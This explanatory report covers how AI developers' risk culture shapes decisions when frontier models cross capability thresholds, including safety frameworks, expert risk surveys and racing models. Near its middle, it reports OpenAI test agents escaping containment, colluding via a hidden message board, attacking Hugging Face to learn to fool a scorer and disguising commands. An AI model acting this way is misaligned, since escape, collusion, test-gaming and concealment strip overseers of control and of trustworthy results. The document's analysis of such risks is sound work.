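# How AI developers' risk culture affects safety when frontier models cross dangerous capability thresholds

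## What are capability thresholds and developer risk culture?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet built. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all train such models. A single model can write software, summarise a contract and plan a chemistry experiment. Some of its abilities are both useful and dangerous. For example, a model that finds flaws in a web browser can help an engineer fix them or a thief exploit them.

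The larger developers have published policies for handling such abilities. These are generally called frontier safety frameworks, though each company has its own name for them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. METR, the research organisation that had proposed the idea, compared the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that twelve companies had one by December 2025, and that nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds.

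A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a model could cause severe harm unless stronger safeguards are in place. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as security against theft, monitoring, training that makes the model behave as intended or refuse harmful requests, and limits on who may use it. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm that a company or a society will accept. If a car's top speed is its capability, the risk threshold is the number of road deaths a country will accept. Staying under that number depends on brakes, drivers and roads as well as engines.

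Developers use the two in sequence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the developers' industry body, describes an "if-then" structure: if a model crosses a capability threshold, then the company must judge whether the model, with its safeguards, is safe enough to train further or to deploy. The "if" is now fairly concrete, but companies haven't clearly defined what counts as safe enough. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but doesn't say what probability that means. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against practice in industries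 such as aviation and nuclear power. No company reached 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, so people inside each company have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity

OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly worsens dangers that already exist. A Critical model opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. In cybersecurity a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

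- With tools attached, it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". It must manage this "in many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human stepping in.
- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person gives it nothing more than a broad goal.

A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, so no fix exists. A hardened system is one that its owners have strengthened against attack. To meet the exploit condition, a model must succeed against a wide range of systems, not just one or two. The strategy condition requires the model to devise a new strategy on its own. It might do this without many zero-days, for instance by finding a new way to control the machines it has broken into.

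The threshold's key terms are not quantified. It is unclear how many systems count as "many", or whether a hardened browser is "critical" in the way that a power station's controls are. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic called the High threshold vague and thought the Critical one sounded extremely high. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that a model had met the Critical threshold, less than three years after publishing its first framework.

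OpenAI's rules require adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, they also require safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four capability thresholds but none for cyberattacks, which Anthropic covers in a separate legal document with its own capability tiers. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, includes a cyberattack threshold called "Cyber uplift level 1", which a model reaches if it gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so this capability threshold includes a risk estimate. To apply it, an assessor must consider the model's skill and also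 estimate who would attack and what they would damage.

### From forecast to release

Suppose testers give an early version of a model twenty recently disclosed browser flaws, and it builds working attacks on twelve. Everyone in the company sees the same result, but the company's response depends on a series of judgements, from forecast to release.

The process starts with a forecast of how capable the finished model will be. OpenAI applies its framework to any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, and in doubtful cases its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides whether a model is covered. Optimistic researchers expect capability gains to level off and schedule the next test for the end of training, while cautious ones expect the gains to continue, schedule a test midway and start building safeguards immediately. Google uses the forecast to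 set an "alert threshold", which is meant to give warning before the model reaches the actual capability threshold. Its staff may also move the alert threshold if they judge that the model is still far from the actual one and the risk is acceptable.

The full test comes next, and evaluators choose how hard to push the model. A score of twelve out of twenty describes what the model can do with a particular set of tools, time limit and number of attempts. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, because better tools and methods may draw out more. A team that hopes for a low score can still report twelve and stop there, while a team that fears a high one examines the eight failures, gives the model a better debugger and ten times as many attempts, and reports the new result.

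The threshold determination is the developer's formal finding that a model has, has not or may have reached the threshold. OpenAI's automated tests have pass marks fixed in advance, but the advisory group then applies "holistic judgment" to all the evidence. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or order a deeper study. The finding depends heavily on where members place the burden of proof. An optimistic member would want proof that the model has crossed, and would argue that twelve browser flaws are hardly "many" critical systems. A cautious member would treat the model as having crossed unless there was proof that it had not. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company concedes that it cannot yet give highly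 specific detail in advance on which evaluations will be decisive. Google concedes "some level of subjective analysis".

If the finding is that the model has crossed the threshold, engineers build safeguards, testers attack them, and OpenAI's advisory group judges whether the remaining risk is small enough. If the model refuses nine in ten harmful requests, an optimistic reviewer might see a strong result backed by monitoring, while a cautious one would worry that an attacker can keep asking until the model complies. The group also considers marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if a rival has released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, as long as OpenAI announces the change, the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. The Frontier Model Forum warns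 that judging risk this way can produce "risk creep", in which many small increases, each defensible alone, compound.

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision on whether to continue training. That person hears the advisory group's recommendation but can act without it, and the board can reverse the decision. After a Critical finding, an optimistic leader would conclude that the existing protections are close enough to a Critical standard and continue the run, while a cautious leader would stop it and lose weeks. For misuse dangers such as cyberattacks, Google requires safeguards like refusals and monitoring only before external release, so the same test result need not interrupt training, although Google also sets a security level for the model's files.

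Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company before or without public release, is easy to overlook because no customer is involved. OpenAI sends significant new agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) through the same route from advisory group to leadership even when only staff will use them. An optimistic management trusts its staff with a useful tool and hands it out the day it works, while a cautious one isolates the model first because a model capable of hacking would have access to the company's code. OpenAI notes that a model able to escape its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it runs, could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. For cyber models at the High level, it therefore requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before "large-scale" internal use, but it does not quantify "large-scale".

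Release is the last decision, and companies with identical results might make it differently. One might open the model to everybody and rely on fixing weak points as users find them, while another might start with a few vetted users and watch. At OpenAI the decision again belongs to the chief executive or a delegate, who accepts whatever risk remains. At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, but the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve if an argument about marginal risk plays a major role. Google assigns the decision to an unnamed "appropriate governance function".

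### Risk culture

A company could take the optimistic branch at nearly every one of these steps without clearly breaking a written rule. Which branch its people take depends in large part on risk culture: the shared beliefs, incentives and habits that decide how an organisation notices, discusses and acts on risk. (Nuclear power and other hazardous industries have an older term, safety culture, for a culture that gives safety the priority its importance calls for.)

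Risk culture has three parts. Attitudes are what people believe about the danger. An engineer who thinks catastrophic cyberattacks happen only in films will see a score of twelve out of twenty on a dangerous-capability test as a product milestone. Incentives are what people gain or lose by being cautious, including bonuses, shares, launch dates and standing among colleagues. Research norms are how people treat anomalies, deadlines and dissent. They determine whether a tester who sees a strange log entry investigates it or reruns the test, whether a late evaluation delays the launch, and whether a junior researcher can tell senior colleagues that a safeguard does not work. These parts can conflict. For example, employees who are worried about a model may still release it on schedule if their pay depends on it.

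Risk culture is distinct from both written policy and technical skill. A policy records what the company has promised, while culture shows in how staff act when the policy's wording, such as "sufficiently" or "many", leaves a lot open to interpretation. Technical skill limits how good the tests and safeguards can be, and culture governs whether anyone uses that skill to investigate unwelcome questions. For example, even the best exploit developers might stop at the first reassuring score instead of building an evaluation that finds a model's full ability.

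Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' frameworks on risk culture, which they divided into tone from the top, risk awareness and a "speak-up culture". Eight companies scored 10% or less. NVIDIA scored highest at 75%, and xAI tied with Anthropic at 50%, although xAI's 5% for its treatment of risk was the lowest of all. The scores measure what companies have written about culture, and the researchers acknowledge that documents may not reflect actual practice, which makes culture hard to judge from outside.

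### Why a crossing is a hard moment

Risk culture hardly matters while a model is plainly harmless, because optimists and worriers make the same decision. Near a capability threshold, the evidence no longer settles disagreements about risk, so people fall back on what they already believed. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from records of how often components fail, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, but estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and the numbers that exist often come from consulting experts.

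Delay is also expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports "great cost and delays" after the company tightened security around its research. OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The delays and added computing are certain and immediate, while the benefit is that an accident does not happen. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. That may well be right, but a company with a launch to protect would also have a motive to believe it.

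The company that develops a model writes the threshold, designs the test, interprets the score and earns the revenue if the model is released. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the group that advises it. Developers can also change a threshold as a model approaches it. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its framework now that models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Such revisions can be sensible, since developers learn more about a danger as they get closer to it, but by then they can also see whether their model will cross the threshold.

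Outsiders have little power to correct AI developers. If OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants independent testing, it brings in outside testers "when available and feasible". Anthropic commits to a full external review in only two cases. The first is when a risk report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and omits information that an outside researcher would need. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. Anthropic would not have to commission one just because a model was close to a dangerous cyber capability.

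## Do AI developers underestimate the danger of their systems?

A developer can underestimate danger in several ways. It might give too low a probability to catastrophe, meaning something like the death of much of humanity or a permanent loss of human control. It might expect a dangerous capability to arrive later than it does, for example in 2030 instead of 2027. Or it might overestimate how well its safeguards work. A developer can make one of these errors without the others. For example, it can be pessimistic about the next decade and still put too much faith in the monitoring around the model it releases next week.

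Errors about dates are the easiest to find, because a written forecast can be compared with the date the capability arrives. Misplaced trust in safeguards is harder to detect, because companies seldom publish predictions of how often a safeguard will fail, which outsiders could compare with the number of failures. Most of the evidence therefore comes from incidents. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe are the hardest to check, because if a researcher says 10% and humanity survives, the estimate may still have been right. Outsiders can only check these estimates indirectly, by looking at whether other informed people give similar numbers, whether the people making the estimates forecast smaller events well, and whether anything in their position would bias their judgement.

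### What developers say

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting a model's goals to match what its developers intend), publicly agreed. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But GDN Online reported that he also called the risk from existing models "low". Developers assess whether existing or nearly finished models have crossed a capability threshold, so his view of existing models is more relevant to those assessments than his estimate for the next decade.

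Other leaders have given similar estimates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and Elon Musk of xAI has put the risk of extinction as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

Sam Altman wrote in 2015, shortly before co-founding OpenAI, that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman has since sounded more optimistic. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, tracks such remarks in *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). Altman asked the US Senate in 2023 for federal licensing and outside audits, but told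 Congress in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has moved the other way, calling for extreme caution in 2026.

Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known scientist at the time, dismissed the danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the risk as below 0.01%. The evidence on Chinese developers is thin and second-hand. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed a professor from China who described the country's AI companies as "very application oriented" and mainly interested in making money. That is one academic's impression from 2025, and executives at those companies may think differently in private.

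These people weren't all answering the same question. Hubinger meant the death of everyone within ten years, while Amodei meant a broader class of bad outcomes with no time limit. But Hubinger's figure is more than a thousand times LeCun's, and different definitions can't explain a gap that large, so at least one of them is badly wrong.

### What surveys of researchers find

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One version of its main question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. AI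 Impacts tried four variations on the question, and according to its *FAQ*, the median was 5% on three and 10% on the other.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, think this kind of survey is misconceived. They object that it treats researchers as having special insight into the future and that the group behind it focuses on existential risk. In June and July 2024, they instead asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 4,260 people in their final sample, 3,718 wrote an answer. About 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. A further 4% named alignment and control. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, adds that the figure for existential risk was 3% in both academia and industry.

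The two results are compatible. Someone can believe in a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about losing a job next year, and the open question captures whatever is foremost in their mind. The survey also predates the agents of 2025 and 2026. Another of its results is more relevant to underestimation: 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier official survey. Either researchers know more about the benefits or they are too fond of their own field, and the survey can't show which.

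Newer estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. In May and June 2026 it asked for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians under two assumptions about progress:

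| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow-progress scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Much of the disagreement about danger is therefore about how fast AI will progress. The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050.

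Experts' estimates are much higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) consulted 272 experts in late 2025 over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. It defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society. The experts put the chance of such harm by 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities alone at 21.5% (95% confidence interval about 17% to 26%) if companies and governments carried on as they were, and at 12% if they took "pragmatic" precautions. Losing $100 billion is far more likely than losing a tenth of humanity, so the two panels may disagree less than they appear to.

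Hubinger looks pessimistic compared with these figures. His estimate of a more than 10% chance that everyone dies within a decade is well above the panel's median for a lesser disaster by 2050, even when the panel assumes rapid progress. So senior safety researchers at Anthropic don't underestimate the risk of catastrophe relative to outside estimates, though those estimates could themselves be too low.

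It would be a mistake to extend that to everyone who works in the industry. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only about 18 respondents worked in industry, and many of them need not have worked anywhere near a frontier model. The least worried respondents also tended to know the least about safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% had never come across "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. (It is the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself and acquire resources.)

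Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and every participant at a frontier company described regular internal discussion of AI that improves itself. Academics were more sceptical, and one PhD student said that raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The 182 invitations produced only 25 interviews, so the study can't give reliable proportions. But it does suggest that the label "industry" groups engineers who add chatbots to shopping sites with researchers who test the next frontier models for bioweapons knowledge.

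### Forecasts against outcomes

Forecasts of AI capability are easier to score than forecasts of danger. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 domain experts and superforecasters, and by 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of AI progress, and that the error was large. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this question and three about test scores, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. The four outcomes are correlated, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

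People who follow AI closely did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, marked the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly. These were some of their median forecasts:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 40% solved | 40.7% |
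| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% solved | 80.9% |
| Professional hacking competitions (Cybench) | 62% solved | 82% |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear rating to "High" | 30% likely | Happened |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were accurate on mathematics and slightly overestimated models' software abilities. They underestimated abilities in hacking and biology, which capability thresholds are meant to detect. Epoch AI found two reasons in the forecasters' written explanations. Many doubted that models could give novices much help with biological weapons, and some expected companies to avoid reporting alarming results, which was too cynical in this case.

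AI continued to progress faster than experts expected in 2026. In April and May, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person needs. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR measured an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that in the late summer of 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. About a year later, an OpenAI model proved one of these seven famous mathematical problems, each of which has a million-dollar prize.

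Most of these forecasters worked outside the AI developers, so this evidence doesn't show that developers underestimate the danger. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings. The leaders have so far been more accurate than the panel about the speed of progress, though nobody has scored their forecasts systematically and some insiders have raised false alarms. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away.

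Forecasting the speed of AI progress well also doesn't show that someone is right about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk was close to zero.

Someone who forecasts AI capabilities well can still misjudge how a model will use them. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, placed third among the 421 entrants in the 2025 survey. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Cotra joined the independent investigation and later wrote that she had begun with a "fundamentally incorrect conception" of what happened. From OpenAI's first account, she had pictured a few agents breaking out separately, or one agent launching several helpers. The investigators found that 1,200 agents, all meant to be isolated from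 one another, had communicated through a makeshift message board, and that about 700 of them had worked together on the attack.

Cotra had also assumed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. They had already found a way to work out any answer, and most of those involved in the attack wanted to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. Some gave up their own runs to gather information for the others. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined, an agent had disguised a command it was running. Cotra now thought that within six months frontier agents would probably be able to set up a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company. That forecast may prove too pessimistic, and she was already worried about AI takeover. Her list of surprises is stronger evidence, because investigators could check it against the logs. It concerns how the agents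 behaved and how far their containment had failed, which scores on mathematics and coding tests would not have revealed.

### Why people close to a system might misjudge it

Motivated reasoning is the habit of scrutinizing evidence less when it supports a conclusion we like. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues assigned pairs of people to opposite sides of a road-accident lawsuit, then gave both the same case file. Each person privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. People on the injured side guessed much higher than their opponents. The gap shrank when people learned their side only after reading the file. A launch team is like the people who knew their side first, because it reads the test results for its safeguards already knowing which result would allow it to release on schedule.

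Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in September 2026 that more senior employees tended to be more concerned, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Senior staff usually own the most shares, so if self-interest led developers to underestimate danger, we would expect them to be less concerned. But they can give a high estimate of the risk over the next decade without delaying a launch, whereas ruling that this month's model is unsafe can delay one. If incentives distort judgement, they should therefore affect ratings of current models and safeguards more than estimates of long-term catastrophe, though this is a conjecture. A fair test would be to have a launch team and reviewers with no stake in the launch date rate the same evidence separately.

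Optimism bias can occur without a financial motive. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their own prospects with their classmates'. On average, they thought they were more likely to have good fortune and less likely to have misfortunes such as illness, which can't be true of a whole class. AI companies would show a similar bias if each thought itself less accident-prone than its rivals.

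Specialists may also be too optimistic about their own technology. In the 2022 tournament, climate technology experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. AI specialists also leaned towards fast progress, but this made their forecasts more accurate. The same optimism about safeguards would lead developers to expect fixes to work sooner and better than they do.

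The people who give these estimates are a self-selected group. Participants from the frontier companies told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. People who find the work unacceptable may never apply, or may quit as Coxon did. Those who remain tend to expect enormous effects from AI and to accept building it, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it looks. Self-selection can have a large effect on estimates. When researchers put the extinction question to people who had chosen to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts survey.

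### Are the warnings exaggerated?

Developers may instead overstate the danger because it makes their products sound powerful. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people took it for "fear marketing". The sceptics Field and colleagues interviewed made a similar point about capabilities, arguing that frontier companies answer to investors, who reward big promises. Alarm might also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Altman's request for licensing in 2023 fits that theory.

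His opposition to government approval two years later does not fit the idea that the company was seeking regulatory advantage. The New York legislator Alex Bores has noted that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. A company seeking regulatory advantage would have welcomed at least some of those rules. The lobbying better fits a company that wants credit for its concern without accepting the constraints, or one whose lobbyists and safety researchers want different things.

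The case that developers' warnings are sincere is fairly strong. Altman called AI a threat to humanity before OpenAI had anything to sell. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He wrote that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express more fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger's post was also poor marketing, since David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, responded to the row by demanding a pause to the share offering. But sincere estimates can still be wrong, and a company can benefit from a warning that its staff believe.

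In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because businesses, laws and habits change much more slowly than AI models' test scores. That would leave time to notice problems and fix them. They also argue that safety doesn't depend on the model alone. The harm from an AI-written scam email, for example, depends on spam filters, banks and the police, so they would put more effort into those defences and less into predicting superintelligence. O'Donovan and colleagues see support for this view in their survey, in which most researchers worried about how people would use AI and few worried about AI escaping control.

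A survey of worries can't show that the worries are justified, and some later evidence goes against the essay. The companies' revenue in 2025 was almost twice what a group of AI enthusiasts had forecast, which suggests that adoption isn't always slow. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before society had adopted them. Neither objection undermines the essay's point about defences, which is also a reason to doubt any single number for the danger of a model, including Hubinger's.

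The same company can both exaggerate and underestimate the danger of AI. Its leaders might overstate how soon superintelligence will arrive and how well their current safeguards work, both of which would appeal to investors.

### Why build something that might kill everyone?

Some developers judge the risk worth taking. Amodei's 25% estimate leaves a 75% chance of avoiding the worst, and Anthropic talks of "enormous benefits" as well as unprecedented risks. The more common justification is that somebody will build the technology anyway, so it is better for a careful developer to lead than a careless one. According to TechSpot (2026), Coxon attributed this reasoning to Anthropic, saying its staff understand the stakes but believe "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Coxon said that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the stakes.

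The argument holds only if frontier AI is coming whatever any one company does. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, takes that view. "We can't pause," he said in September 2026, "because the Chinese won't pause." The professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed a year earlier said Chinese companies were much less interested in superintelligence, but that may be out of date.

The company also has to be more careful than its rivals, by enough to make a difference. Every developer has reasons to believe this of itself, but Weinstein's study of students shows that such a belief is weak evidence on its own. Written policies are also weak evidence, since Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's framework no higher than xAI's on risk culture.

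Finally, a careful company's entry must not make the race much more dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careless company would reach superintelligence with a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a careful one with 10%. If the careful company is sure to get there first, its presence halves the risk. Now suppose that the extra competition makes both hurry, adding five percentage points to each figure, and that the careful company has only an even chance of winning. The risk is then half of 15% plus half of 25%, which is 20%, the same as if the careful company had stayed out. The benefit of joining therefore depends not only on the company's care but also on its chance of winning and on how much the competition speeds everyone up. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted ranked competition between developers among the five most severe AI risks, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophic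 harm by 2030.

In the argument's favour, a company that builds frontier models can set an example that others follow, as Anthropic did with its frontier safety framework. A company that never built them would have had less chance to study dangerous behaviour in the newest systems, and probably less influence.

The argument is troubling because it works at any level of risk. It would justify building at a 10% chance of catastrophe, and equally at 50%, as long as the rival seemed worse. An employee who accepts it can therefore raise their estimate of catastrophe year after year without changing their work. The people who bear the risk also have no say. The same experts rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable to AI risks, while giving developers and governments the most responsibility for reducing them. The Washington Times (2026) quoted Coxon calling acceptance of the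 race a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", the office messaging service. For the argument to be more than an excuse, a company would have to say in advance what evidence would make it stop, and then stop when that evidence appeared.

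## Why might the riskiest developer be the first to cross a threshold?

If a company stops at a capability threshold when it should, this does little good if a rival carries on. The judgement of whichever developer moves first therefore matters more than the average developer's. Two formal arguments from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute suggest that the first mover will take too much risk. The first is that some developers may misjudge the risk, even if they all want only what is best for the world. The second is that competition can push companies to take too much risk without any of them making a mistake.

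### The most optimistic developer decides

If any member of a group can take a step alone, it happens as soon as the most optimistic member approves, however many others object. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse and illustrates it with the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a livestock farmer named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits, reasoning that "a few rabbits could do little harm". Many other people could have done so and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and became a major pest.

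Their model has N actors, all of whom care only about the common good. The step has a true value V*, which is positive if the step does more good than harm. Nobody knows V*. Each actor estimates it with an independent random error d, and goes ahead if the estimate, V* + d, is above zero. F(d) is the probability that an error is no larger than d. When the step is harmful, V* is negative, and an actor goes ahead only if its error is larger than −V*. The probability of that is

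p = 1 − F(−V*)

The world avoids the step only if all N actors hold back, so the probability that at least one of them takes it is

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose five developers have each trained a model that can find zero-day exploits, and any of them could release it to the public. The true value of a release is −1, but each developer estimates it with an independent error that is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A developer releases its model if its error is above 1, because its estimate is then positive. This happens 16% of the time. Each developer therefore holds back 84% of the time, and all five hold back 42% of the time, which leaves a 58% chance that at least one releases its model. That chance would be 29% with two developers and 82% with ten.

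None of these developers is biased, and the average of their five estimates would usually be fairly close to −1. But the developer with the highest estimate determines whether the release happens, and that estimate is about +0.16 on average. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and overpay. The reverse error, in which all five developers wrongly hold back a release worth +1, would happen only about once in 10,000 cases.

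A careful developer could correct for the unilateralist's curse. Its decision changes the outcome only if nobody else would release the model, so it should ask what it would believe if all the others had decided against release. That should make it require a higher estimate of the release's value before going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when true values and estimation errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best minimum estimate is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. With four developers and a true value of −1, raising the minimum from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of a harmful release from 50% to 9%.

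*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, stresses that the curse applies in full only to people who skip this correction. In one of its examples, 15 researchers each receive a private hint, correct 75% of the time, about whether publishing a paper would do good. If everyone with a favourable hint published, a harmful paper would come out 99% of the time. Rational researchers would act on a favourable hint only about 15% of the time, which would cut that figure to roughly 43%, but a beneficial paper would then go unpublished 18% of the time. Rationality therefore helps a lot but still leaves many errors of both kinds, and a majority vote would do much better.

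It is also hard for a chief executive, who would have to treat being the only one willing to release a model as a sign of having missed something. Companies that each believe they are more careful than their rivals are likely to draw the opposite conclusion.

### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a model that doesn't assume developers make errors or have good intentions. In it, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

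A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team dislikes a rival's success. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

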